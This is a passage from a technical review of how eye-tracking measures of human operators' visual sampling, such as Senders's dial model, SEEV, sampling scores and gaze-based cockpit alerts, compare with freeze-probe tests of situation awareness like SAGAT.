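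The students also responded to each pointer's current position and speed. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement also drew their eyes. Senders had predicted this, comparing the task to reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. A sensible person looks up sooner if the baby was last seen near the edge.

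His "conditional" models quantify this. If a pointer's average position is zero and it last read y, the best estimate of its position τ seconds later is ρy, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²). σ is the pointer's usual spread, and ρ is the correlation between its positions τ seconds apart, which for Senders's signals is sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ). For example, the 0.48 Hz dial has a spread of 100 degrees and a limit at 100 degrees. Suppose an observer wants to look again once there is a 10% chance that the pointer is over the limit. If it last read zero, they can wait 0.53 seconds. If it last read 70 degrees, they can wait only 0.15 seconds, so in practice they should not look away. Because the safe wait depends on the last reading, a fixed rate of looking does not suit both cases.

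### The SEEV model

Bandwidth alone therefore cannot predict where people look, and it takes no account of how much a display matters. Christopher Wickens's SEEV model adds the missing factors. Salience is how strongly a display attracts the eye, for instance by flashing. Effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something new there, which is close to Senders's bandwidth. Value is how much it matters to notice what is there. A common form of the equation is:

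P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) stands for the probability of attending to area A. The capital letters are the area's scores for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the small letters are their weights. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. The result is a score rather than a true probability, so analysts need to compare it with other areas' scores. Another published version multiplies expectancy by value instead of adding them.

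We can score the speed and mode displays from the earlier example using invented numbers, with all the weights set to 1. The speed display moves constantly and is close to where the pilot usually looks. The mode display is small, further away and rarely changes, but missing a change could have very serious consequences.

| Display | S | EF | EX | V | Adding EX and V | Multiplying EX and V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
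| Speed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 2 − 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 |
| Mode | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 − 2 + 1 + 3 = 3 | 1 − 2 + 1 × 3 = 2 |
| Mode's share of the total | | | | | 33% | 22% |

These shares predict where people will look. To find where they should look, an analyst can drop salience and effort, because being dull or far away doesn't make a display less important. The mode display's share then rises by 11 percentage points, to 44% if expectancy and value are added or 33% if they are multiplied. This rise measures how much attention the panel's design draws away from the mode display. A designer could reduce the difference by making mode changes flash or by moving the display closer.

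The choice between adding and multiplying expectancy and value matters most for rare failures. If the mode almost never changes, its expectancy is close to zero. If the two are multiplied, the operator then has almost no reason to check the mode, whereas if they are added, its value still counts in full. Multiplying is closer to calculating the expected loss from not looking, but it works only if the analyst gives a rare disaster a large enough value.

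SEEV has fitted pilots' gaze well. Eisma cites a 2011 study by Steelman, McCarley and Wickens in which a version of the model accounted for about 90% of the variance in percent dwell time. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues fitted the scanning of 12 pilots in a simulator with a model that used only expectancy and value, carried over from an earlier experiment. Another variant, N-SEEV, predicts whether pilots will notice an unexpected event. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested it against how often pilots missed such events in 25 studies.

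A close fit does not mean that the pilots looked where they should have. If they all neglected a distant display, a model that included effort would correctly predict the neglect. The factors are also hard to separate. Eisma points out that a fast-moving dial is more salient, and that people may also assume it is more important.

### When a miss is evidence of complacency

These models matter most when an operator misses a failure in an automated system. In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a miss alone cannot show complacency, which means trusting the automation too much and checking it too little. People can look at only one place at a time, so even a perfect observer with several displays to watch must sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. The operator is complacent only if they checked the automation less often than an optimal observer would have.

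An ideal observer looks at Senders's slowest dial once every 16.7 seconds. If a fault appears there at a random moment and stays visible for five seconds, that observer will miss it 70% of the time. Someone who checked every 10 seconds would be more vigilant than the ideal observer but would still miss half of such faults. An experimenter who counted only misses would call both observers complacent.

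*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the argument to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model calculates how efficient different ways of dividing attention are, and the most efficient one was the same however reliable the automation was. In existing data, people with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they improved over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor monitoring, they should have become less efficient.

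Moray and Inagaki's logic is sound, but it requires an agreed optimum, and a small change in assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether an observer looked often enough. Senders's rule of 2W looks a second assumes that each look reveals only the pointer's position. If the observer can also see how fast the pointer is moving, each look gives two measurements instead of one, and W looks a second are enough. The students in the replication looked at the fastest dial 0.51 times a second, which is far too seldom by the 2W standard of 0.96 but often enough by the W standard of 0.48.

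Peripheral vision complicates the comparison further. In an informal trial with larger dials and clearer thresholds, Eisma and colleagues found that one person could do the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen. An eye tracker would have recorded that person as ignoring most of the dials. This is less of a problem for small text.

Differences in skill also make it hard to set a standard for how often an operator should look. Eisma describes chess research in which experts made fewer fixations than weaker players but performed better, because they took in whole groups of pieces at once. A standard based on the number of looks would make the better players appear less attentive. Pilots may also perform equally well with different scans, but the studies by Fitts and colleagues and by Colvin and colleagues cannot confirm this because they report no individual performance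 scores. Until researchers compare the scans of pilots who perform equally well, an unusual scan alone is not evidence of poor scanning.

It is safer to set a maximum gap between looks at each critical item, meaning a piece of information that the supervisor needs for a decision and that the researcher names in advance. Operators can then check the items in any order. Senders's rule can supply the limit for a value that moves continuously. It gives no usable rate for a mode display or an error log, because these change in sudden steps, at times that earlier readings may not predict. Their limit has to come from the task, as it did for the aircraft on a collision course. It is the time before the consequences become serious, minus the time the operator needs to respond.

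## Scoring gaze against the changing state of the system

A maximum gap shows when a look is overdue, but not whether the operator missed anything by looking elsewhere. To find that out, an analyst also needs a record of what the system was doing, timed by the same clock as the gaze record. Two measures combine these records. The sampling score is the share of critical events during which the person looked at the event's location. Awareness deviation is the normalised difference between a variable's current value and the value the operator last saw.

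### Why gaze needs a record of events

In the invented aircraft record, the averages were the same whether or not the person caught the second mode change. Schwerd and Schulte likewise point out, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, that a pilot can monitor efficiently for most of a real flight and still fail to notice one thing in a few critical seconds.

The same eye movements can mean opposite things in different situations. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver whose eyes move a lot may be keeping track of hazards if there are many, but is probably distracted if there are only one or two. In their example, a driver sees a moped rider about to pass a parked sports car. The car has someone at the wheel and its front wheels are turned to the left, so it may pull out and force the rider to brake or swerve. Whether the watching driver glanced at that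 car is much more informative than how long they looked at parked cars in general.

The simplest way to take the situation into account is to decide beforehand which objects matter. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Kristin Moore and Leo Gugerty, which found that air traffic controllers who spent more time looking at important aircraft performed better and scored higher on SAGAT. Moore's 2009 dissertation on the same line of research, *Comparison of Eye Movement Data to Direct Measures of Situation Awareness*, describes how much work this takes. She analysed the gaze of 11 controllers in a simulator and asked them about three aircraft in each scenario, chosen partly because experienced controllers rated them as priorities. Each controller's commands changed the traffic, so she had to mark the areas of interest by hand for every person, in 41 to 73 scenes per scenario.

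Time spent looking at an important aircraft is still an average, so it doesn't show whether the controller looked at the aircraft after it changed course. In a driving study in the same dissertation, Moore measured gaze only while a hazard was present. Participants watched short simulated traffic scenes, each containing a potentially hazardous event lasting 3 to 30 seconds, and then answered a question about the event. Those who answered correctly had looked at the event for 44% of its duration, and those who answered incorrectly for 27%.

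### The sampling score

De Winter and colleagues scored each event separately. They used the recordings of the 86 students in the 2018 repeat of Senders's six-dial experiment, who had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find every moment at which a pointer crossed its threshold.
2. Count the crossing as sampled if the student fixated on a square around that dial within half a second before or after it.
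3. Count it as detected if the student pressed the space bar within the same one-second period.
4. Divide the number of sampled crossings by the total to get the student's sampling score, and the number of detected crossings by the total to get the performance score.

The table combines all the students' crossings.

| | Pressed | Did not press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the dial | 20,839 (60.8%) | 13,445 (39.2%) | 34,284 |
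| Did not look at the dial | 5,208 (28.4%) | 13,135 (71.6%) | 18,343 |
| Total | 26,047 (49.5%) | 26,580 (50.5%) | 52,627 |

The period starts before the crossing because students could see a pointer approaching its threshold. In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) found that the press nearest to a crossing typically came 0.06 seconds after it, too soon to be a reaction to the crossing.

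Counting looks made before an event would be a mistake if the event happens without warning. In the invented aircraft record, the person's last look at the mode display ended at 8.4 seconds and the mode changed at 9.0. If the analyst accepted looks up to a second before the change, the person would get credit for sampling the change, although the display still showed the old mode when they looked. For a sudden change, the period for counting looks should start at the change and end when it is too late to respond.

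### How much a look changes the odds

We can also use the table to calculate how strongly a look suggests that the student detected a crossing. The odds of detection are the number of detected crossings divided by the number missed, which for all crossings together is 26,047 / 26,580, or 0.98.

Students had looked at the dial in 80.0% of the crossings they detected and 50.6% of those they missed, so a look was about 1.6 times as common (80.0 / 50.6) when they detected the crossing. By Bayes's rule, learning that the student looked multiplies the odds of detection by that ratio. This raises the odds from 0.98 to 1.55, a probability of 60.8%, as shown in the table.

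There was no look in 20.0% of detected crossings and 49.4% of missed ones. A missing look therefore multiplies the odds of detection by 20.0 / 49.4, or about 0.4. This lowers the odds to 0.40, which corresponds to the 28.4% probability in the table.

These factors are modest. If they also applied to an operator who normally detects 90% of events (odds of 9 to 1), a look would raise the chance of detection to 93%, and the absence of a look would lower it to 78%. An analyst who took a missing look as proof of a missed event would therefore be wrong almost four times out of five.

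Not looking would probably be stronger evidence that an operator had missed a line in an error log than that they had missed a moving pointer, because the line is much harder to read from the corner of the eye.

### Why the score works better for people than for events

The correlation between sampling and detection was 0.31 for individual crossings. It comes directly from the table:

φ = (20,839 × 13,135 − 13,445 × 5,208) / √(34,284 × 18,343 × 26,047 × 26,580) = 0.31

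Whether a student looked accounts for only about 10% of the variation in whether they detected the crossing, based on the squared correlation. Much of the rest depends on factors such as how long they looked, how the other pointers behaved and how difficult the dial was. Eisma and colleagues found that the average detection rate ranged from 16% on the hardest of the 42 dials in the videos to 66% on the easiest.

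De Winter and colleagues instead compared each student's sampling and performance scores, and found a correlation of 0.78. Each score averages about 610 crossings, so most of the random variation averages out. The difficulty of the dials also matters less, because everyone watched the same videos.

Suppose one student looks at 75% of crossings and another at 55%, and both detect 60.8% of the crossings they look at and 28.4% of the others. The first will detect about 52.7% overall and the second about 46.2%. This difference of 6.5 percentage points is impossible to see on a single crossing, but it becomes visible over 610 crossings, where chance typically shifts a score by only about two points.

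The higher correlation does not mean that an individual look is more informative. It may also partly reflect effort, since a keen student is likely to look around more and press more often. An employer could perhaps use the sampling score to identify which supervisors monitor poorly, but not to establish whether one of them noticed a particular fault. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the method made too many errors on individual crossings for real-time feedback, and suggest that taking the timing of looks into account could improve it. They also note that they compared gaze with performance in the same session, so it is not yet known whether the score predicts later performance.

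### Presses meant for another dial

Students used the same key for all six dials, so the researchers could not tell which dial a press was for. The software went through the threshold crossings in order and matched each one to the nearest press. If a student pressed for one dial just as another pointer crossed its threshold, the software could match the press to the wrong crossing.

This could have happened often, because there was about one crossing a second. The 2018 and 2019 papers do not give the total number of presses, but *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) does for a repeat with 33 students and shortened versions of the same videos. Those students pressed 0.592 times a second and detected 46.8% of crossings. About 80% of their presses matched a crossing.

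Random pressing would not have done much worse. If crossings occur at random about once a second, the chance that at least one falls within half a second of a given press is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Someone pressing at random 0.592 times a second could therefore get credit for up to 0.592 × 0.63, or 37%, of crossings. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because two presses sometimes fall near the same crossing. Even so, presses meant for other dials could plausibly account for most of the 28.4% of crossings that students "detected" without looking.

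The 2023 experiment also tested whether peripheral vision explains these detections. In half the trials, the screen showed only a circle, slightly larger than one dial, around the point where the student was looking. Detection fell from 46.8% to 31.1%, so peripheral vision helped. But it may have helped mainly by showing students where to look next, rather than by letting them detect crossings without looking. Students also pressed 37% less often with the restricted view, which would have reduced accidental matches.

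Matching presses to the wrong crossings could considerably change the value of a look. Suppose half of the 5,208 presses credited to crossings without a look were really for crossings on dials that the student was looking at, which the software had scored as misses. Correcting the table would raise the factor for a look from 1.6 to 2.2, lower the factor for a missing look from 0.4 to 0.17, and raise the correlation from 0.31 to 0.52. The opposite error is also possible, since the software can count a press for a neighbouring dial as a hit on a crossing that the student looked at but missed. Giving each dial its own key would largely prevent these errors.

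### Awareness deviation

The sampling score requires a list of events. Schwerd and Schulte's measure instead continuously estimates how out of date the operator's knowledge is. It works as follows:

1. When the pilot fixates on an instrument, store the value it is showing. This is the value the pilot is assumed to know.
2. Compare the stored value with the current one to get the difference, d.
3. Calculate the awareness deviation, 1 − exp(−|d| / c), where c is a difference that would be substantial for the task.
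4. If the deviation stays above a limit for a set time, alert the pilot.
5. When the pilot looks at the instrument again, replace the stored value, which returns the deviation to zero.

For airspeed, Schwerd and Schulte set c to 30 knots. Suppose the pilot last looked when the speed was 300 knots.

| Current speed (knots) | Difference from last look | Awareness deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 |
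| 310 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 320 | 20 | 0.49 |
| 330 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 360 | 60 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.96 |

The alert limit is 0.6, which corresponds to a difference of −30 × ln(0.4), or 27.5 knots. If the difference stays above this for two seconds, a computer-generated voice tells the pilot to check the speed. If the pilot then looks and sees 400 knots, the deviation drops to zero. If the speed later falls back to 300 knots without another look, the deviation rises to 0.96 again.

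The exponential puts different kinds of information on the same scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 30 knots in speed, 200 feet in altitude or 3,000 metres in position along the route gives a deviation of 0.63. For text, modes and on-off indicators, d is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if something has. With c set to 1, any unseen change gives 0.63, just above the limit. In the invented aircraft record, the deviation for the mode display would be 0.63 from 3.0 seconds until the person looked at 4.0 seconds, and again from 9.0 seconds to the end. With the five-second delay that Schwerd and Schulte used for messages and warnings, the alert would come at 14.0 seconds.

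The formula ignores how a value changes between looks. If the speed rises from 300 to 400 knots and returns to 300 before the pilot looks again, the deviation returns to zero, although the pilot never knew about the change. A sampling score would count this as a missed event. For a fault that comes and goes, the analyst needs to record the highest deviation reached or treat the fault as an event.

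It also doesn't account for what the pilot expects. At a climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute, the change in altitude since the last reading exceeds the limit after 11 seconds, and the alert follows two seconds later, even though a pilot who started the climb on purpose knows that the altitude is changing.

### A trial with ten pilots

Schwerd and Schulte tested the alerts in a fighter-jet simulator with ten pilots who had between 500 and 29,000 flight hours. The pilots had to hold a specified altitude and speed and follow a route without an autopilot. About 3.5 times a minute, a simulated gust disturbed either the altitude or the speed. Because visibility outside was poor, pilots could notice this only by looking at the displayed values. They also had to respond to messages and to two warnings. Each pilot flew for half an hour without alerts, then for half an hour with them.

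In the flights without alerts, pilots with a higher average awareness deviation tended to make larger errors, as the correlations in the table show. The next two columns give the average time from a change to the pilot's first look at the relevant display.

| Task | Correlation between deviation and error | First look, no alerts | First look, with alerts | Change in error with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
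| Altitude | 0.88 | 0.93 s | 0.83 s | Fell, but not significantly |
| Speed | 0.75 | 1.25 s | 1.09 s | Fell significantly |
| Route | 0.65 | 1.01 s | 1.70 s | Rose, but not significantly |

The correlations are high, but with only ten pilots they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the speed correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.94. Six of the ten pilots made no route errors, so the route-error correlation depends largely on the other four.

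Part of the relationship may also be built into the measures, because both depend on how much the value moves. Suppose two pilots both look at the altitude every five seconds, but one holds it within 50 feet of the target while the other lets it swing by 300 feet. The second pilot will have both a larger error and a larger awareness deviation. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that poor monitoring caused the errors. The sampling score avoids this problem because it records only whether the person looked.

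The alerts mainly helped with unusually long delays. Pilots typically looked at a changed altitude, speed or route before the alert was due, so the alert could not have made them faster. But the average time before they looked at a new message fell from 7.93 to 3.18 seconds, and for warnings from 3.96 to 1.23 seconds. A few very slow responses in the first flight account for most of this improvement, and there were only 20 warnings in each condition.

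Every pilot flew with the alerts second, so practice may explain some or all of the gains, though it would not explain why route tracking got worse. Schwerd and Schulte suggest that alerts about speed and altitude distracted pilots from the route, or that pilots had learned to ignore the route alerts. The system issued route alerts even to pilots who were making no route errors, because it checked only whether the position had changed since the last look, not whether it was wrong. The researchers had not told the pilots how the system worked, and several said they did not understand why an alert had come when their values were within limits. They lost trust after a few such alerts.

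Schwerd and Schulte's *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement* describes a later test. They interviewed eight fighter pilots about what information each decision required, then tried 12 kinds of message and map indication with three pilots. The pilots rated the system positively, but wanted alerts only when they needed to act. In a few situations, they stopped monitoring a display because they relied on the system to alert them, so an alerting system can change the looking behaviour it measures. When the pilots concentrated on one demanding task, the system produced more alerts about everything else, just when they were most likely to ignore them.

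### Alerts based on gaze alone

*Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA)* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2019) describes a system that compares a pilot's current scan with a database of standard scanning, built from the recorded gaze of 16 airline pilots. If the pilot deviates too far, for instance by going too long without looking at the speed, a spoken alarm redirects their attention.

Suppose this system allows at most eight seconds between looks at the speed. A pilot who has not looked for ten seconds gets an alarm even if the speed has stayed at exactly 300 knots. Another pilot looked three seconds ago, but the speed has since fallen by 40 knots. This pilot gets no alarm, although awareness deviation would be 0.74. The database also has the weaknesses of any standard based on skilled pilots' habits.

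When five airline pilots tried the system during simulated landings, it directed their eyes to critical instruments, but according to Schwerd and Schulte, their flying did not improve and false alarms lowered their ratings of the system. Lounis and colleagues concluded that the system should also use flight data to reduce unnecessary alerts. Schwerd and Schulte's trial suggests that this is not enough, because their system did use the aircraft's state and still produced false alarms. Such a system would also need to account for what the pilot intends and which changes require a response. *Enhancing Pilot Situational Awareness with Eye Tracking* (Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents another adaptive system that uses eye tracking to support pilots.

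### Counting every look as perception

The sampling score and awareness deviation both count any look at the right place as perception of what was there. In the dial experiment, students looked at the dial but did not press for 13,445 (39.2%) of the crossings they sampled. Some of these may have been looked-but-failed-to-see errors. In others, the student may have looked away before the crossing, pressed too late, or pressed in time but had the press credited to another dial. The data cannot separate these explanations, so 39.2% is not an estimate of how often people look without perceiving.

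The assumption is riskier in an alerting system. Suppose the speed has risen from 300 to 400 knots, and the pilot glances at the display while thinking about a radio message and doesn't register the number. The deviation drops from 0.96 to zero, which cancels the alert while the pilot still needs it. If the speed then stays at 400, no further alert will come. Schwerd and Schulte also defined detection as the first look at the relevant display, so their results cannot show how often this happened. An alert that drew a pilot's eyes to the display would have counted as a success whether or not the pilot registered the speed.

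Moore's driving study suggests when the assumption fails. Some participants did a distracting phone task while watching the traffic. Among those without the task, people who answered correctly had looked at the hazard for 49% of its duration, compared with 28% for those who answered incorrectly. Among those with the task, the figures were 32% and 27%, and the difference was not significant. The link did remain in the busier scenes, with seven cars, but disappeared in those with four. The same amount of looking may therefore produce less awareness when a person is distracted.

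One possible correction is to reduce the deviation after a look only in proportion to the chance that the person took in the value. If that chance were 80%, a glance at the 400-knot reading would lower the expected deviation from 0.96 to 0.19 instead of zero. But the chance would probably depend on the display, the length of the look and how distracted the person was, so researchers would have to measure it with a test of perception that doesn't rely on gaze.

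## How gaze measures compare with tests of awareness

Researchers can test whether gaze is related to awareness by recording where people look and then asking them what they know. People who look more at relevant things often give better answers, but not consistently, and researchers disagree about whether the inconsistency comes from the gaze measures or the questions.

### What the reviews found

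*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 articles that compared physiological measures, most often eye tracking, with direct tests of awareness. Fixation counts and dwell time correlated with the tests in some experiments, but blink rate and pupil size, which people do not consciously control, did not.

At least one gaze measure correlated significantly with SAGAT scores in four of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant. At least one correlated significantly with self-ratings in three of the five studies that used SART and one of the two that used the Crew Awareness Rating Scale.

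The SAGAT count of four successes in ten studies fits two very different conclusions. If researchers test ten independent gaze measures in a study, the chance that at least one will reach significance by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so the count could arise even if gaze and awareness were unrelated. But with 20 participants, a true correlation of 0.4 would reach significance only about 42% of the time, so four in ten is also what we would expect if gaze and awareness were moderately related in every study. Larger studies in which researchers choose the gaze measure in advance could settle the question.

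Small samples also make published correlations look stronger than they are, because with 20 people a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant. Yiu and colleagues cite a 2017 study of people interacting with robots in which fixation time had a rank correlation of 0.61 with SAGAT scores, but the typical relationship is probably weaker.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, recommends SAGAT as current best practice. It describes physiological measures as proxies that also respond to workload and stress, and notes that eye tracking covers only the perception level. None of the 14 reviews gave figures for the reliability of physiological measures, so it is unclear whether the same person would get a similar score twice.

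The reviews also differ on whether pupil size is linked to awareness. *Situational Awareness Assessment of Drivers Boosted by Eye-Tracking Metrics* found a link, but did not state which measure of awareness it compared pupil size with. Zhang and colleagues found no link, and their result deserves more weight because they compared pupil size with named tests.

In some of the studies where gaze did not correlate with a test of awareness, gaze did correlate with performance, while the test was only weakly related to performance. The test may have been the poorer measure in those studies.

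### When people look more and know less

People who look more are not always more aware. Yiu and colleagues' participants fixated more often and for longer when they had to click on an aircraft's last position, or show both its position and its heading, than when they only had to pick its callsign. But they scored lower on position (65%) and heading (71%) than on callsigns (93%). Yiu and colleagues suggest that the higher workload made people less able to take in what they looked at.

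This comparison is between tasks, and the paper does not report whether the people who looked most within each task scored highest. A hard task can make everyone look more and answer worse, even if the people who look most still score highest. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because the callsign task offered four choices, whereas the position task counted a click as correct only if it fell within about 64 pixels of the aircraft.

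Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) saw something similar with an automated aid in *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*. Eighteen professional forecasters, with an average of 19 years' experience, assessed flash-flood risk using four panels of maps. In half the trials, software could outline the areas where rainfall had passed a flood threshold. With the aid available, the average number of fixations on a panel rose from 123 to 148, but the average awareness score barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.34. Someone with only the gaze data might have concluded that the aid improved awareness.

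### Predicting awareness from gaze

Other researchers combine many gaze measures in a statistical model and test how well it predicts awareness scores. Argyle and colleagues tested forecasters' awareness of past, present and future conditions, mostly by having them click on a blank map. Forecasters who spent longer on the panel showing how rare the rainfall was tended to score higher. An extra thirty seconds was associated with a score about 0.06 higher, a little under half the typical spread between scores. But the scenario also affected scores, so gaze accounted for only part of the model's predictive power.

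In *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021) studied the moment when a driver has to take over from an automated car. Thirty-two people watched 33 clips of traffic, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then rebuilt the scene by placing the other vehicles and indicating whether each was faster or slower than their own. The awareness score combined errors in the number, position and speed of the vehicles.

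In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) had 31 people monitor and control a simulated aircraft. The simulation froze at unpredictable times, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. They wore six kinds of sensor, including eye-tracking glasses and electrodes to record brain activity (EEG).

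In *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants wearing augmented-reality headsets gave chest compressions to a mannequin while the headset displayed guidance on their depth and speed. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to "bleed" or "vomit". The headset then blocked the participant's view, and the researchers asked what had happened and what the participant planned to do. They rated awareness as poor in 24 of 60 trials, and 19 of those were failures of perception.

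| Study | Levels tested | Main result using gaze | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | All three, combined | Gaze and scenario explained 28% of the variation in scores | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mainly perception | Correlation of 0.719 between predicted and actual scores | No split by person described |
| Smith and colleagues | All three, separately | Q² of 0.13 for perception, 0.13 for comprehension and 0.23 for projection | No |
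| Qu and colleagues | Perception, comprehension and choice of action | 83% accuracy in separating good from poor awareness | Yes |

Testing on new people matters because gaze habits and ability differ between individuals. A model trained on some of a person's trials and tested on the rest can do well by recognising that person's habits. It may fail with a supervisor it has no data on.

Smith and colleagues' Q² is 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is an actual score, ŷ the predicted score and ȳ the average. A Q² of 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. At 0.13, the typical error is only 7% smaller than with guessing the average. Even 0.13 may be too high, because the researchers averaged each score with those from the freezes before and after it, so scores they held back for testing could share answers with scores they used for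 training.

It is also odd that gaze predicted projection better than perception, which it should reflect most directly. One likely reason is that the model used measures such as fixation duration, pupil size and how repetitive the scan was, but not which instruments the person had looked at. Such measures may indicate how hard someone is working, but not whether they have read a particular instrument, such as the fuel gauge.

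Zhou and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.719, but it does not fit well with their model's errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.121, while ordinary linear regression on the same gaze data had a typical error of 0.126 and a correlation of 0.361. For well-calibrated predictions, error = spread of scores × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The regression results imply a spread of about 0.135, so a correlation of 0.719 should give an error of about 0.094. An error of 0.121 would normally go with a correlation of about 0.44. The researchers calculated the two models' results in different software, which may explain the mismatch.

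Clip length may also explain part of the model's ability to predict awareness. People had the poorest awareness after one-second clips, which also left them little time to check the rear-view mirror. Fixations on that mirror were the model's most important gaze variable, so the model may partly have been detecting short clips.

Qu and colleagues' 83% accuracy is the most relevant result for supervising people who were not in the model's training data. Always guessing "good" would have been right about 58% of the time, and a simple logistic regression reached 76%. However, the 83% comes from only 60 trials, which the researchers divided into many overlapping seven-second windows.

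All these windows ended before the bleeding or vomiting began, so the model could not have used a look at the incident itself. People who later showed good awareness had already been making longer, faster eye movements and spending less time on the virtual guidance. The model therefore detected whether someone was in a good state to notice a problem. That could help a warning system, but it cannot show whether a supervisor saw a particular error.

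### The dispute over SAGAT

All these comparisons assume that the tests themselves measure awareness well. De Winter and colleagues dispute this, and list six faults of freeze probes:

1. Memory fades while people answer. In one study, people lost spatial information during the 14 seconds they took to report it.
2. The interruption can change how people do the task when they resume it.
3. Answering questions in front of a blank screen is a different activity from monitoring.
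4. The questions reach only conscious knowledge, but practised operators do much without conscious attention, as drivers do when changing gear.
5. A few freezes cannot capture how awareness rises and falls between them.
6. People rely on displays to hold information for them, and the freeze takes the displays away.

Mica Endsley had already answered some of these objections in 1995. She found that delay and interruption had only minor effects on SAGAT scores. She also argued that people can recall information they processed automatically, that multiple-choice questions help them do so, and that people who expect questions will try to remember more. But someone memorising values for a test may not be monitoring as they normally would.

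Evidence is mixed on whether freezing a task to test awareness harms performance. Endsley's 2021 review found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that measured this, but De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment on anticipating road hazards in which people did worse with freezes than without them.

The objection that SAGAT hides the display during questions is harder to answer. De Winter and colleagues describe a study of people planning a task together by voice alone, by video or through a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the technology became richer, apparently because people no longer had to remember information that the equipment stored for them. A designer who relied on SAGAT would have chosen voice alone. However, memory matters when a supervisor has to connect a value on one screen with something they saw on another ten minutes earlier.

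Endsley defends SAGAT largely on its sensitivity, the share of studies in which it detected a difference that theory predicted, such as that between experts and novices. Her 2021 review put this at 85.5% across 152 studies and 94% in the 64 studies that used the technique as intended, compared with 64% for SPAM. These results are strong, but studies that find a difference are more likely to be published. Researchers also have more chances to find one when they analyse each question separately, as they do when they try many gaze measures. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity came from reviews by Endsley, who invented the technique, although many other researchers had carried out the underlying studies.

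How well SAGAT predicts performance is less certain. De Winter and colleagues list correlations of 0.41 for 41 pilots handling simulated emergencies, 0.44 for 190 people avoiding crashes in a driving simulator and 0.52 for 18 people controlling air traffic. Other studies found no significant relationship, including one with 42 people on a missile control task and one with 36 control room operators. In a study of 89 people, adding SAGAT to ordinary cognitive tests did not improve predictions of air traffic control performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate relationship between awareness and performance overall.

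### A direct comparison

De Winter and colleagues compared the two approaches in the dial experiment. After each video, the screen went blank and the students drew where each pointer had been. They put 57.7% of the pointers on the correct side of the threshold, when guessing would give 50%. Their probe scores correlated at 0.20 with the share of crossings they had detected, while the sampling score correlated at 0.78.

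This comparison favours gaze partly because the probe scores were much noisier. Each student's probe score came from 42 dials, while the sampling score came from about 610 crossings. If the dials were equally hard, chance alone would give the probe scores a standard deviation of √(0.577 × 0.423 / 42), or 7.6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so only about a fifth of the variance in probe scores reflected real differences between students.

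That fifth is the score's reliability. Noise limits the score's correlation with any other measure to roughly the square root of its reliability, about 0.46. Correcting for the noise would raise the correlation of 0.20 to about 0.43, which is still well below 0.78 but much closer to it.

Some of the questions were also nearly impossible to answer. The formula for Senders's signals implies that a reading of the fastest dial is almost useless for predicting the pointer's position a second later. A student could therefore remember their last look perfectly and still have to guess. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably do better on a meaningful, interactive task.

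The two sides also use different standards. De Winter and colleagues judge a measure of awareness by whether it predicts performance. Mica Endsley has since co-authored *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which judges physiological measures by whether they agree with SAGAT. An EEG-based index predicted SAGAT scores, but a measure of blood oxygen in the brain did not correlate with them. Neither standard is neutral, because performance also depends on skill and luck, and agreement with SAGAT is convincing only to people who already trust SAGAT.

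### Why the two can disagree

Eye-tracking and freeze probes would not always agree even if both worked perfectly, because eye-tracking records where people looked and a freeze probe records what they can report afterwards.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the item | Took it in and remembered it | Did not take it in, forgot it, or looked before it changed |
| Did not look at the item | Saw it from the corner of the eye, inferred it, heard it from a colleague or guessed | Missed it |

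Suppose a pilot checks the fuel, sees that there is plenty and doesn't bother to remember the number. A minute later, the pilot answers a freeze probe about the exact amount incorrectly. The gaze record and the probe result are both correct, because the pilot did check the fuel and no longer knows the figure. Neither shows that the pilot failed to perceive what mattered, that there was enough fuel.

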